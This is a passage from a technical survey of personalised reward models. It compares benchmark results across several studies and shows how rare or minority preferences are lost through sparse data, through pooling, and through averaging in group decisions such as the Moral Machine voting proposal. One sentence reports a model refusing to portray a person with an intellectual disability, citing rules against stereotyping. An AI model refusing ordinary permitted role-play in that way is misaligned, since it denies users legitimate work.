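With a weight of 2, this is 4 if everyone holds the value and 0.04 if 1% of users do. Both are above zero, so rarity alone does not prevent fast learning in Kang's sense. But the evidence about the component shrinks in proportion to ε. If users arrive at random, collecting 1,000 comparisons from people who hold the value takes about 1,000 rounds if everyone holds it and 100,000 if 1% do. Kang's upper limit on the learning time grows with the inverse square of the evidence, so it would be about 10,000 times higher for the rare value. The coherence bound for film ratings also became stricter in inverse proportion to the size of the group.

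Average regret, like average error, would hardly reveal the problem. Learning the component depends on the group's share of the feedback, which developers can raise by recruiting more people who hold the value or by asking them more questions. Developers who don't know who these people are can instead recruit more people in total. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on how far a model's error on its training data can differ from its error over the whole population. For a fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each comes from a different person. Learning a person's weights still requires several comparisons from that person.

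By this measure, the real data sets are small. If 1% of people hold a value, LoRe's 643 training users from PRISM would include about six of them. At 3.84 comparisons each, they would supply about 25 comparisons, many of them unrelated to that value. There is an 82% chance that none of the 20 training workers in the Reddit data would hold it.

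## Tests of personalised reward models, including on a minority user

Most of the results so far come from researchers testing their own methods, often on simulated users that suited them. Dong and colleagues ran eight methods on the same three data sets. Two of the eight do not personalise: an existing reward model left unchanged, and a shared reward model trained on everyone's choices. The other six are:

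- a shared model that also sees the user's ID
- a separate model for each user, trained only on that user's choices
- a pooled model, which trains one network on everyone's choices but learns a vector for each user
- Variational Preference Learning, which computes a code from a user's comparisons
- Group Preference Optimization (GPO), a small network that practises on many users to predict a person's choices from examples of that person's other choices
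- a language model that sees the three of the user's past comparisons most similar to the new prompt

The pooled model's training makes the following quantity as large as possible, averaged over all recorded choices:

α · log P(choice | this user) + (1 − α) · log P(choice | generic user)

The model fits the generic user's single vector to everyone's choices, so the second term trains the network to predict what most people like, and the first trains it to predict how each person differs.

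### Disagreement and room for personalisation

Dong and colleagues measure disagreement as the share of comparisons on which at least one user differs from the others, and as the share on which at least 30% of users go against the majority. With eight users, 30% means three or more, so a lone dissenter counts only in the first measure. They also calculate how often each user agrees with the majority, which a minority user does less than half the time.

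The table gives these measures, followed by the accuracy of three methods with the largest training sets.

| | P-SOUPS | Reddit summaries | PersonalLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 6, simulated | 5 people | 8, simulated |
| Any disagreement | 100% | 49% | 87% |
| At least 30% against the majority | 98% | 27% | 16% |
| Majority vote's accuracy, by user | 51–59% | 81–87% | 33–93% |
| Shared model | 49% | 64% | 74% |
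| Separate models | 80% | 62% | 86% |
| Pooled model | 86% | 68% | 88% |

P-SOUPS gives its users opposing preferences about expertise, informativeness and style, so they disagree about almost everything. In most PersonalLLM disagreements, only one or two of the eight users differ from the rest.

Dong and colleagues call the gap between users' consistency and the shared model's accuracy the room for personalisation. Simulated users are perfectly consistent, so the room is 51 points on P-SOUPS and 26 on PersonalLLM. Nobody measured the consistency of the Reddit workers, but if it is 90%, the most that Dong and colleagues think likely, the room is also 26 points. However, a shared model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right 81–87% of the time for these five workers, so only about 3 to 9 of the 26 points depend on knowing who is choosing. The rest is room for a better shared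 model. The pooled model gained 37 points over the shared one on P-SOUPS, 14 on PersonalLLM and 4 on Reddit.

Compared with a separate model for each user, pooling added 6 points on P-SOUPS and Reddit and 2 on PersonalLLM. With only 1,000 training comparisons, it gained at most one point on PersonalLLM and Reddit and lost 19 on P-SOUPS, although pooling might be expected to help most when data are scarce. Even 1,000 comparisons is more than 100 per user, many more than most real people supply.

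### User 8

PersonalLLM's eight users are existing reward models, each of which always chooses the answer it scores higher. The majority vote predicts User 8's choices only 33% of the time. The next table compares accuracy on User 8 with the average for the other seven.

| Method | User 8 | Other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Existing reward model | 40% | 65% |
| Shared model | 35% | 77% |
| Shared model with user's ID | 36% | 79% |
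| Variational Preference Learning | 35% | 77% |
| Pooled model | 57% | 88% |
| Separate model | 71% | 82% |
| GPO | 81% | 71% |

The shared model predicted only 35% of User 8's choices correctly, so reversing all its predictions would have made it right 65% of the time. A separate model for User 8 reached 71%, which shows that their choices follow a learnable pattern. The pooled model learned only part of that pattern. Compared with separate models, it was 14 points less accurate for User 8 but 6 points more accurate on average for the other seven users. Average accuracy across all eight rose from 81% to 84%, so a developer who looked only at the average would choose the pooled model.

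GPO did best for User 8, but its accuracy was below 50% for two other users. Variational Preference Learning matched the shared model's accuracy to the percentage point for all eight users. Either posterior collapse or a copying mistake in the published table would produce this result. Collapse is made more likely by the results on PersonalLLM, where the average accuracies of Variational Preference Learning and the shared model also stay within a percentage point of each other at every training set size.

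User 8 is a reward model, not a person. It is perfectly consistent, makes up an eighth of the population and supplies as much data as any other user, so its preferences are easier to learn than those of a real person with rare values. It disagrees with the majority two times in three, which may mean that it is a poor reward model whose choices represent nobody's values. Simulated users are still standard in this field. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (September 2026) tests its method on PersonalLLM and two versions of UltraFeedback-P, all with constructed users.

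### Larger simulated minorities

In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in larger populations. They used PersonalLLM's reward models to simulate 100 users, each with 20 comparisons for training and 20 for testing. The minority was the 15 users whose choices the others supported least. In a second data set, DSP, 500 simulated users each preferred one of five writing styles. One style had 60% of the users, another had 25%, and the three minority styles had 5% each.

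| Method | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared model | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| Pooled model | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Pooled, extra weight for minority | 73.3% | 90.1% | 72.7% | 76.4% |
| PAFO | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |
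| Minority specialist | 86.7% | 74.5% | 82.7% | 49.4% |

The specialist is the pooled model after further training on the minority's choices alone. It scored 86.7% on PersonalLLM, so erratic choices do not explain the pooled model's 70.3%. GPO, the best method for User 8, was the worst for this minority. This may be because the users here gave far fewer comparisons, but the reversal makes it hard to recommend any one method for minorities.

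PAFO is designed to keep what the specialist learned about the minority without making predictions worse for the majority. It starts from the specialist and trains it on everyone's choices. It also trains the model to match the specialist's predictions for minority users and the ordinary pooled model's predictions for everyone else. It requires labels for who is in the minority only during training. On PersonalLLM, it correctly predicts 14 more of the minority's 300 test comparisons than the pooled model does, and five more than simply weighting the minority more. The DSP result is firmer because it rests on 1,500 comparisons. All the test users had also supplied training data, so the experiment does not cover new users.

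### New users

Dong and colleagues did test new users, on PersonalLLM. The shared model was right 74% of the time. Using the separate model of the most similar existing user gave 73–75%, and training the shared model further on the new user's own comparisons gave 71–73%. GPO reached 83% with 30 comparisons and 85% with 100 or 300, matching separate models trained on a full data set.

This is the study's most encouraging result for sparse feedback, but 30 comparisons is several times as many as the average new user in PRISM supplied. The figures are also averages over newcomers, so they do not show what would happen to a newcomer like User 8.

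### The personalisation tax

A model that learns one person's tastes might lose some of its general judgment. Dong and colleagues call this loss the personalisation tax. To measure it, they took a reward model that already did well on RewardBench, a standard test of safety, reasoning and chat, and trained it further on each data set.

They summarise the loss as up to 20% on safety and reasoning. In their detailed results, separate models trained on P-SOUPS lost 20 points on ordinary chat, but only 10 on safety (from 92% to 82%) and 7 on reasoning. A shared model trained on the same data lost 31 points on chat, 22 on safety and 26 on reasoning. Separate models also kept more of their general ability than the shared model on the other two data sets, and lost none on the Reddit data.

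The loss therefore seems to come from training on these comparisons, whether or not the model personalises. That is still a reason to retest a reward model's safety after fitting it to anyone's preferences. The published losses are averages over users, so a model fitted to someone with unusual preferences could lose more.

### Whether better predictions lead to better text

Apart from PReF's trial with 28 volunteers, the tests with real people so far have mostly asked how well a model predicts choices between answers that already exist. Rezk, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment*, asked whether better predictions lead to better writing. Training a separate language model for every user would be too expensive for a large service, so they kept one language model and used each user's reward to steer it. At every step, the language model proposes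 its likeliest next tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the system picks the one with the highest value of

log π(token) + λ · r(token)

Here π is the probability the language model assigns to the token, r is the user's reward for the text with that token added, and λ sets how strongly the reward counts.

They first checked whether this combined score still ranks a person's preferred answer above the rejected one. They ranked the methods by this test and by ordinary reward accuracy, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. τ was between 0.08 and 0.31 on Reddit summaries and between 0.17 and 0.29 on PRISM. LoRe did well on Reddit, with 83% accuracy as a reward model and 81% when steering. But with most of the other rewards, including a shared one, the combined score ranked answers less accurately than the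 language model's probabilities alone.

On PRISM, every personalised method also predicted new users' choices less well than a shared reward model. The shared model scored 64.5% on the full test set, compared with 62.7% for PReF, the best personalised method, and 56.5% and 60.3% for two versions of LoRe. LoRe has now beaten a shared model on PRISM in its designers' own test and lost in two later ones. Rezk and colleagues used a small reward model with half a billion parameters, which may have limited the methods' performance. They also blame released code that does not reproduce the published results, and earlier papers that left out a shared baseline.

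To judge the writing itself, they built a data set of researchers' abstracts and the titles those researchers gave them. The system writes a title for a new abstract, and ROUGE-1 measures how many words the generated title shares with the real one, on a scale from 0 to 100. The table shows results for a language model with 7 billion parameters.

| Method | Accuracy at predicting choices | ROUGE-1 of generated titles |
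|---|---|---|
| No reward and no examples | – | 45.5 |
| Shared reward | 85.0% | 46.0 |
| LoRe | 65.6% | 46.0 |
| LoRe, alternating training | 85.0% | 41.1 |
| PReF | 51.5% | 45.8 |
| Variational Preference Learning | 43.6% | 37.6 |
| Random examples from the user | – | 47.4 |
| Most relevant examples from the user | – | 48.9 |

LoRe and the shared reward differed by 19 points in accuracy but produced equally good titles. Across four sizes of language model, the correlation between reward accuracy and ROUGE-1 was slightly negative. The best personal reward did no better than the shared one, so steering by a personal reward had no benefit on this measure.

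The last two rows use in-context learning, which puts eight of the user's past comparisons in the prompt and involves no training. Choosing the most relevant comparisons beat the best reward method by 2.9 points. But the language model needs to be large enough to use the examples. For a model with half a billion parameters, they lowered the score from 40.3 to 40.0.

Rezk and colleagues also show how a poor test could hide these results. The shared reward model scored the titles it had steered above the unsteered ones 99.9% of the time, although their overlap with the real titles was only half a point higher.

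Two features of the data limit these conclusions. In each training comparison, the rejected title belongs to a different paper with a similar abstract, so a model can often tell which title fits without knowing anything about the author. This may be why the shared reward did so well. The examples may also have helped by showing what academic titles look like in general. To separate this effect from that of the author's personal style, the researchers would have to try another author's examples.

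### Giving users each other's parameters

In September 2026, Ma, Zhang and Zhao reported a control of that kind for reward models in *Rethinking Personalized Generation*. The task was to explain why a product or place would suit a particular user of Amazon, Yelp or Google. For each case, a language model prompted with a summary of the user wrote 64 explanations, and a reward model picked one. ROUGE-L scores the chosen explanation from 0 to 1 by how closely it follows the wording of an explanation based on the user's own review.

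The personalised methods were fitted to each user with comparisons from up to eight of that user's earlier reviews. On the Amazon data, GPO scored 0.269, Variational Preference Learning 0.263, PAL and PReF 0.260, and LoRe 0.250. When each user's fitted parameters or examples were replaced with another user's, the score of every trained method changed by at most 0.0008. The differences between the methods must therefore come almost entirely from how well they judge explanations in general, rather than from what they learned about each person.

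Ma and colleagues explain that the profile was already in the prompt, so all 64 explanations were personalised before any reward model scored them. The reward models only had to judge which explanation came closest to the user's own, and that judgment seems to be much the same for everyone. The result is also consistent with the methods having learned almost nothing personal from so few reviews. Repeating the exchange on explanations written without the profile would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

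### Personalized RewardBench

The same three researchers and four others had earlier built a benchmark for personal preferences, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They started from 2,830 questions, each from a different user and each with a rubric, a list of about five things the user wanted the answer to cover. Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote two answers to each question, one that follows the rubric and one that deliberately avoids it. A reward model passes if it scores the first answer higher.

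Human annotators scored the preferred and rejected answers from 1 to 5. The preferred answers averaged at least 4.8 for following the rubric, and the rejected ones less than 1.5. The two were much closer in general quality, with preferred answers averaging 4.9 to 5.0 for helpfulness and rejected ones 4.3 to 4.6.

| Model | Information about the user | Arts | Lifestyle | Society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
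| Gemini 3 Flash | Rubric and profile | 97.8% | 99.1% | 98.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | None | 72.4% | 75.9% | 75.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | None | 67.3% | 70.7% | 73.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | None | 65.5% | 70.9% | 66.8% |
| Variational Preference Learning | Profile | 62.7% | 70.5% | 66.7% |
| GPO | Profile | 60.6% | 66.6% | 68.5% |
| PAL | Profile | 52.0% | 56.7% | 57.3% |

The best score without the rubric, about 75% on average, comes from a model given no information about the user. This is the benchmark's equivalent of the mean baseline, and it is high because much of what people asked for is what anyone would want from a good answer. Personalisation could add up to about 23 points, but all three personalised methods in the table scored below the baseline. They were at a disadvantage, because the researchers trained them on Chatbot Arena votes and had to adapt them to users with only one question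 each.

Adding a user's past questions to the prompt made general reward models less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often rose above the baseline, when another model first used those questions to predict the rubric.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* reported new scores in July 2026. Its method uses the candidate answers to write a list of yes-or-no criteria that separate them. With an 8-billion-parameter model trained on general rankings, it scored 73.3%, and a variant scored 73.8%. A conventional reward model with 70 billion parameters scored 68.6%. No scores have been published yet for the strongest models of late 2026, but a more capable model will not necessarily do much better if it still has no information about the user.

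Ma and colleagues argue that their benchmark predicts which reward models will produce better answers in use. They used six reward models to pick the best of 16 answers and to train a language model, then scored the answers against the users' rubrics. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and these scores was 0.26 for picking answers and 0.37 for training. Both correlations are higher than those for two older personalised benchmarks, but with six models they could easily be due to chance. The reward model with the lowest benchmark accuracy came second in both uses.

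Another language model judged the answers and gave those final scores. In *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (June 2026), the scores from trained reward models had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with people's ratings of personalised answers, and strong language models did no better. The raters agreed only moderately with one another. Some of that disagreement may be about taste, and ratings from the person who asked for the answer would settle that part.

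## Written descriptions of a person's values in place of numbers

In the title-writing test above, putting a user's past choices in the prompt worked better than steering by any fitted reward, so language models can learn something from a person's data without first turning it into a vector. *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) uses one language model to turn each person's ratings into a value profile, a short written list of what the person seems to value. A second model predicts the person's other ratings from that list. Together, the two models form another autoencoder, this time with text as its code.

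The encoder is a general-purpose model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Its prompt contains some of a person's ratings and instructions to list values or beliefs the person may hold. These should be general enough to apply in other situations, and they can be speculative. The decoder, a smaller model called Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, uses this profile to predict the probability of each possible answer to a new question. Sorensen and colleagues trained only the decoder, using data from half of the people, and tested it on the other half. They left the encoder unchanged, partly to keep its profiles readable.

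### One profile and what it predicts

One test question is whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. Given a profile of someone who puts the collective good above individual needs, the decoder assigns a probability of 94% to "immoral" and 3% to each of the other two answers. Given a profile of someone who believes strongly in individual liberty, it assigns 92% to "moral", 7% to "context" and 2% to "immoral".

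To measure how much a description helps, Sorensen and colleagues train one decoder with the description and another without it, then compare their errors on new people:

usable information = average of −ln P(rating | question) − average of −ln P(rating | question, description)

The decoder without a description learns how people answer in general, so it serves as the mean baseline. Loss is measured in nats, the natural-logarithm version of bits. Suppose someone answers "immoral" to the vaccine question, and the baseline gives each of the three answers a probability of one third. The baseline's loss is −ln(1/3), or 1.10. With the collective-good profile, the loss is −ln 0.94, or 0.06, so the profile provides 1.04 nats of information. With the liberty profile, the loss is −ln 0.02, or 3.91, which is 2.81 nats worse than with no profile. A wrong description that leads to a confident prediction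 can therefore raise the loss by more than a correct one lowers it.

### Raw ratings, profiles and demographics

The table shows the decoder's accuracy, with the usable information in nats in brackets. "Raw ratings" means the decoder saw up to 32 of the person's ratings directly (16 for DICES and 8 for the last two rows).

| Data | Ratings per rater | No information | Demographics | Profile | Raw ratings |
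|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpinionQA: American political opinions | 73 | 52.0% | 61.0% (0.128) | 60.3% (0.117) | 62.3% (0.158) |
| Hate speech in online comments | 43 | 70.5% | 70.7% (0.003) | 74.8% (0.060) | 76.3% (0.079) |
| DICES: toxicity in chatbot conversations | about 400 | 71.8% | 71.6% (0.002) | 75.7% (0.074) | 77.0% (0.105) |
| ValuePrism: moral judgments | 44 | 59.2% | – | 77.3% (0.286) | 77.9% (0.305) |
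| Habermas: British political opinions | 12 | 24.8% | 25.3% (0.016) | 25.8% (0.022) | 27.9% (0.042) |
| PRISM: chatbot answers | 6 | 56.6% | 58.6% (0.005) | 60.4% (0.020) | 58.0% (0.009) |

On OpinionQA, the decoder typically gave a person's actual answer a probability of 37% with no information, 42% with a profile and 44% with raw ratings. Demographics did slightly better than profiles there because they included party and political ideology, but they were almost useless on hate speech and toxicity.

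ValuePrism, the source of the vaccine question, has by far the largest gain, but each of its "raters" is a single value, right or duty rather than a person, which is easy to put into words. The two smallest data sets are closest to sparse feedback, and their results are noisy. On PRISM, giving the decoder only a person's location during the study gave 60.1%, about the same as giving it the profile.

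Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profiles preserve over 70% of the usable information in the raw ratings on the four large data sets. The true share may be lower, because the profiles may have been based on more ratings. In the main text, they describe the two methods as using the same ratings, but according to their technical notes, the encoder used all the ratings set aside for it. On DICES that would be about 200 per person on average, while the decoder with raw ratings used at most 16. On the three large data sets with real people, eight raw ratings were at least as informative as a profile.

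A profile's quality also depends on which model writes it. On DICES, predictions made with profiles written by a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model were worse than predictions made with no information (−0.038 nats).

### Values that nobody else in the data holds

A written profile can state a preference that a latent-factor model cannot learn because none of its components respond to it, such as the wish for vegan recipes in the earlier example. The decoder may have learned from its general training which recipes contain animal products, even if no one else in the ratings data cares.

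Text can also describe unusual combinations of views. One OpinionQA profile describes someone who disapproves of Joe Biden, wants a larger military and puts border security first, but thinks rising gun ownership is very bad for society. A model with a single left–right factor would probably get this person's view of guns wrong.

But the encoder first has to find the rare value in the ratings. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of values may explain the same ratings and the encoder may pick one arbitrarily. One profile based on judgments of online comments includes a belief in traditional gender roles and a susceptibility to conspiracy theories, which is a lot to infer from that evidence.

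The decoder's predictions then have to match the conclusions the person would draw from the value. To check that the predictions follow from the text, the researchers chose pairs of profiles with very different predictions and had Gemini match each prediction to its profile. It was right 80–96% of the time, depending on the data set. The decoder is thus easy to understand, because its predictions are the ones most readers would expect, but it works badly for someone who believes strongly in individual liberty and still thinks that refusing a vaccine is immoral because it endangers others. A prediction of 92% "moral" could be accurate for people with that profile as a group and wrong for this person on every similar question.

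An experiment by Sorensen and colleagues gives some idea of how much individual detail the profiles add. They took 100 profiles and searched for the two, four or eight that best predicted everyone's ratings when each person was matched to one of them. On OpinionQA and DICES, eight shared profiles were slightly more informative than individual ones (0.121 nats against 0.117, and 0.098 against 0.074), so the details unique to each person's profile brought no overall benefit. On hate speech, individual profiles provided 0.060 nats and the eight shared ones only 0.036, so the individual profiles captured differences that eight types miss.

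The study includes no latent-factor model, so it does not show that text can represent more than such a model can. Matrix factorisation, one such model, would probably do well on OpinionQA, where about 10,000 people answered nearly all of the same 77 questions.

### Stereotyped answers

Studies of demographic personas show how a language model can flatten a small group. In *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026) asked eight models to estimate how people with certain traits would answer questions from 15 American surveys. Among real people, the effects of two traits roughly add up. For example, if being Black made an answer 10 points more likely and being Republican made it 15 points less likely, Black Republicans would be about 5 points less likely than average to give it.

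The models mostly responded as if a persona had only one trait. Rennard and Xypolopoulos compared each model's errors for a pair of traits with its errors for each trait alone. In 75–82% of cases, one trait explained the errors better than the two combined. For GPT-4o-mini, their main test model, the figure was 78%. They calculated that, because of noise, it would have been about 40% even if the model had combined the traits perfectly, and 84% if it had always ignored one. Newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, did no better, and instructions to consider both identities did not help. The models were especially likely to ignore race and religion, which had the strongest effects on real people's opinions.

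These models were not trained on the survey answers, unlike the decoder for value profiles. On OpinionQA, that decoder got 0.091 nats from political ideology alone and 0.128 from all the demographic labels combined, so it must have used more than one trait. Training on real answers may reduce the flattening, at least for combinations of traits that are common in the training data.

Some groups face cruder problems. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that models describing themselves as Hispanic people switched out of English up to 10.5% of the time, compared with at most 0.8% for other racial groups. The paper links this to a stereotype of Hispanic people as foreigners. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (2026), one model sometimes refused to portray a person with an intellectual disability, citing rules against stereotyping.

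Richer descriptions may help. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that agents built from interviews with over 1,000 people had smaller demographic biases. But an interview provides far more information than a few ratings.

### Inferring personas from chatbot choices

Three later methods apply written descriptions to choices between chatbot answers. SynthesizeMe, by Ryan and colleagues, checks its guesses about a user against that user's own choices:

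1. A language model sees pairs of answers, guesses which one the user preferred and explains why. The system keeps only explanations that led to correct guesses.
2. It repeats this on ten random subsets of the user's choices and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts some choices it had held back.
3. The model turns those explanations into a persona, and the system selects the most helpful past choices to go with it.

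The persona and examples then go into the prompt of a language model that judges new answers.

*P-GenRM* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to write a new persona and a weighted list of criteria for each request, based on three of the user's past choices. The model then scores the candidate answers against those criteria. Training rewards it for picking the answer the user chose and for covering preferences the user had stated.

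In one published example, a user asks for music recommendations, and the list gives helpfulness 30 points out of 100, accuracy 20 and values 10. When the same user asks whether people are responsible for immoral actions, accuracy gets 25 points and openness to philosophical discussion gets 15, but values drop to 5, even though this user cares more about values on ethical topics, according to the accompanying analysis. A reader can spot this mistake in the text much more easily than in a vector of numbers.

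*EpiPersona* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) returns partly to numbers. Its model turns each of a user's past choices into a vector, then replaces that vector with the nearest entry, or code, in a codebook shared by all users. It combines the user's codes with the current request to write a description of what the user wants or to score answers directly. Someone with a rare value still gets the nearest shared code, so the method can lose minority values, as earlier numeric methods did.

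The next table shows accuracy on real people's choices from the benchmark that Ryan and colleagues built, using the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

| Method | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, no information about the user | 53.7% | 52.8% |
| SynthesizeMe | 61.6% | 55.2% |
| Variational Preference Learning | 54.9% | 58.2% |
| PAL | 56.7% | 54.2% |
| EpiPersona, direct scoring | 57.5% | 58.5% |
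| Shared reward model | 68.3% | 64.3% |
| Shared reward model with SynthesizeMe | 69.7% | 62.7% |
| P-GenRM | 72.7% | 65.3% |

SynthesizeMe performed better than the latent vectors on Chatbot Arena but worse than Variational Preference Learning on PRISM. With a smaller model, it performed worse than the best latent-vector method on both datasets. The Chatbot Arena results are uncertain by 4 to 6 points, so only the PRISM result is fairly firm. A shared reward model performed much better than any of these methods, and adding SynthesizeMe to it made no clear difference.

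Much of SynthesizeMe's benefit came from the examples. With a 70-billion-parameter model, personas alone lowered accuracy on Chatbot Arena from 56.7% to 53.7%, while examples alone raised it to 62.0%. This is consistent with the finding that the decoder gets more information from raw ratings than from a profile.

The personas also contained little that was specific to the user. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to check whether each PRISM persona strongly matched its user's own statement of what they wanted from a chatbot. It classified 56% of the largest model's personas as strong matches, compared with 46–47% when the persona belonged to a different, randomly chosen user.

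P-GenRM is the only method in the table that beat the shared model on both data sets. The shared model that Zhang, Lin and colleagues trained themselves scored 67.2% on Chatbot Arena and 63.3% on PRISM, about 5 and 2 points below P-GenRM. Averaging 16 evaluations based on the user's choices and 8 based on similar users' choices raised P-GenRM's accuracy to 75.9% and 68.1%. Using only the similar users' choices gave 66.9% and 57.7%. The user's own choices therefore matter, although part of this gap may arise because a wrong persona lowers accuracy.

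P-GenRM also needs a minimum amount of feedback. On Chatbot Arena, it scored 59.8% when it used one past choice, 64.6% with two, 72.7% with three and 72.5% with four. With only one or two choices, the shared model would have been the better option.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues also tested it on a new data set, using three past interactions per user to rank six language models' answers. Its average rank correlation with the reference ranking was 0.64, against 0.62 for a general model about 30 times larger. That difference is equivalent to swapping one pair of neighbouring models in every three rankings. Other language models produced the reference scores.

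EpiPersona's lead over Variational Preference Learning is within the margin of error in every test. The paper's own shared baseline scored only 57% on PRISM, while Ryan and colleagues' shared model, which had more training data, scored 64.3%. The two papers probably used the same test, because their scores for Variational Preference Learning are identical.

EpiPersona did have an advantage when a new conversation differed from the user's earlier ones. Its accuracy was about 4 points lower than for similar conversations, compared with 14 to 18 points lower for SynthesizeMe and another text-based method. This is a bad sign for written personas, since general statements about a person's values should apply to new subjects.

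### Results for small groups

Sorensen and colleagues leave to future work the question of which people value profiles represent badly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues looked at small groups by sorting PRISM's users into 50 clusters based on their inferred personas. The clusters had between 18 and 930 comparisons each. P-GenRM's accuracy ranged from 58% to 75% across clusters, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. Chance alone would produce a spread of about that size.

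Giving every cluster equal weight regardless of size barely changed P-GenRM's accuracy, from 65.3% to 65.2%, but lowered that of a shared reward model with 70 billion parameters from 63.4% to 60.6%. The shared model was therefore less accurate for small clusters, a loss P-GenRM mostly avoided. However, the clusters depend on what the system inferred about people. Someone whose rare value it missed would be grouped with people who hold more common values, and the error would not show in the cluster's average.

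A person could at least correct such a mistake in a written profile. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their profiles or write their own, but they did not test whether this improves predictions. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system in which a language model talks with users to help them work out what they want, then turns the result into a reward function. This takes more effort than rating a few answers, but people with unusual values would not have to depend on other people's ratings to make those values known.

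## Deciding for a group from inferred individual preferences

Most of the systems described so far predict what one person wants, so a mistake about someone's values harms mainly that person. Others use the same kind of prediction to make a single decision for a whole group. A minority's values can then be lost in inference, when the system gets people's preferences wrong, or in aggregation, when it has the right preferences but combines them by a rule that gives some people little or no say.

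Suppose 90 people favour a proposal with a strength of +1 and 10 oppose it with a strength of −1, so the average is 0.8. A model with little data shrinks each person's estimate 60% of the way towards that average. The supporters' estimates become 0.88 and the opponents' become 0.08, so the model records a weak "yes" from all 10 opponents, which is loss in inference. If a tenth of the group could block a proposal, this one would fail under the true preferences but pass under the inferred ones. Under majority rule, the 10 opponents lose either way, which is loss in aggregation.

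The average of the estimates is still exactly 0.8, so a system that averages people's preferences would make the same decision with or without this mistake. Checking its decisions would not reveal that it had estimated every opponent's preference wrongly.

### The Moral Machine proposal

Moral Machine is a website where visitors judge dilemmas about a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. In each one, the car must sacrifice one of two groups of people or animals. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed letting models of these visitors vote on what a car should do. Their method has four steps:

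1. Each voter compares some pairs of outcomes.
2. The system fits a preference vector β to each voter's choices.
3. It averages all the vectors into one.
4. When a car faces a dilemma, it picks the outcome with the highest score under the average vector.

The third step exists because a car has a split second to decide and cannot consult millions of models.

An outcome x is a list of 23 features, such as the number of elderly women who would die, whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, and whether they were crossing legally. The chance that a voter prefers x to another outcome z is Φ(β·(x − z)), where β is the voter's weights on the features and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If β·(x − z) is 1, the chance is 84%. This is close to the Bradley–Terry model with a personal reward, except that people chose the features in advance.

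Noothigattu and colleagues used data from 1,303,778 voters, who made 18,254,285 comparisons, or about 14 each. They tested inference and aggregation separately, which few studies do.

| Step tested | Data | What the test compares | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 20 simulated voters, 30 comparisons each | Group's choice from fitted and true vectors | 84.3% |
| Inference | 20 simulated voters, 100 comparisons each | Group's choice from fitted and true vectors | 92.4% |
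| Averaging | Simulated voters, true vectors | Choice from the average vector and from a vote | up to 93.9% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine, 2 options | Choice from the average vector and from a vote | 98.2% |
| Averaging | Moral Machine, 10 options | Choice from the average vector and from a vote | 95.1% |

The 98.2% figure is the most likely to mislead. Both sides of that comparison use the fitted vectors, so the figure would be just as high if the vectors misrepresented the voters. The vote used in the comparison is a Borda count, which with two options picks the one the majority prefers, so a perfect score would mean that the car always sided with the majority.

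The inference test used simulated voters because the real voters' true vectors are unknown. The simulation had only ten features, compared with 23 in the real data, and each simulated voter gave at least twice as many answers as a real one. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that 14 comparisons per voter may be too few for accurate models of individuals. With 14 answers and 23 features, some vector will usually match every choice a voter made, and doubling its length improves the fit further. The published formula has no penalty on length, so the length of the fitted vector is weak evidence of how strongly the voter cares.

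Longer vectors have more influence on the average. If eight voters favour an option by 0.5 points and two oppose it by 2.5, the average is −0.1 and the two win, although they would lose a vote by about 55% to 45%. Averaging can protect a minority with strong feelings, but only if the system measures the strength of those feelings well.

Noothigattu and colleagues expect much of the noise in people's answers to cancel out across voters. In their simulations, increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised agreement from 84.3% to 89.3%, with 30 comparisons per voter. They also cite an argument that combining many people's views cancels out "idiosyncratic moral mistakes". But it also cancels out idiosyncratic values, because the calculation treats them the same way as mistakes.

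### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies the averaging step alone. The paper assumes the system knows everyone's true vector, so any loss comes from aggregation. In its model, the population has two groups, everyone within a group has the same vector of length one, and the difference between the two outcomes in a dilemma is equally likely to point in any direction.

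The groups then disagree on a share of dilemmas equal to the angle between their vectors divided by 180°. When they disagree, the minority gets its way in this share of cases:

angle between the average and the majority's vector ÷ angle between the two groups' vectors

If 80% of a group has the vector (1, 0) and 20% has (0, 1), the two vectors are 90° apart, so the majority and minority disagree on half of all dilemmas. The average vector, (0.8, 0.2), is 14° from the majority's. The minority therefore wins 14/90 of the disputes, or about 16%, which is less than its 20% share of the population. The next table applies the same formula to other cases.

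| Minority's share of the population | Groups disagree on 1/3 of dilemmas | 1/2 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9% | 7% | 5% | 2% |
| 20% | 18% | 16% | 12% | 6% |
| 40% | 39% | 37% | 34% | 26% |

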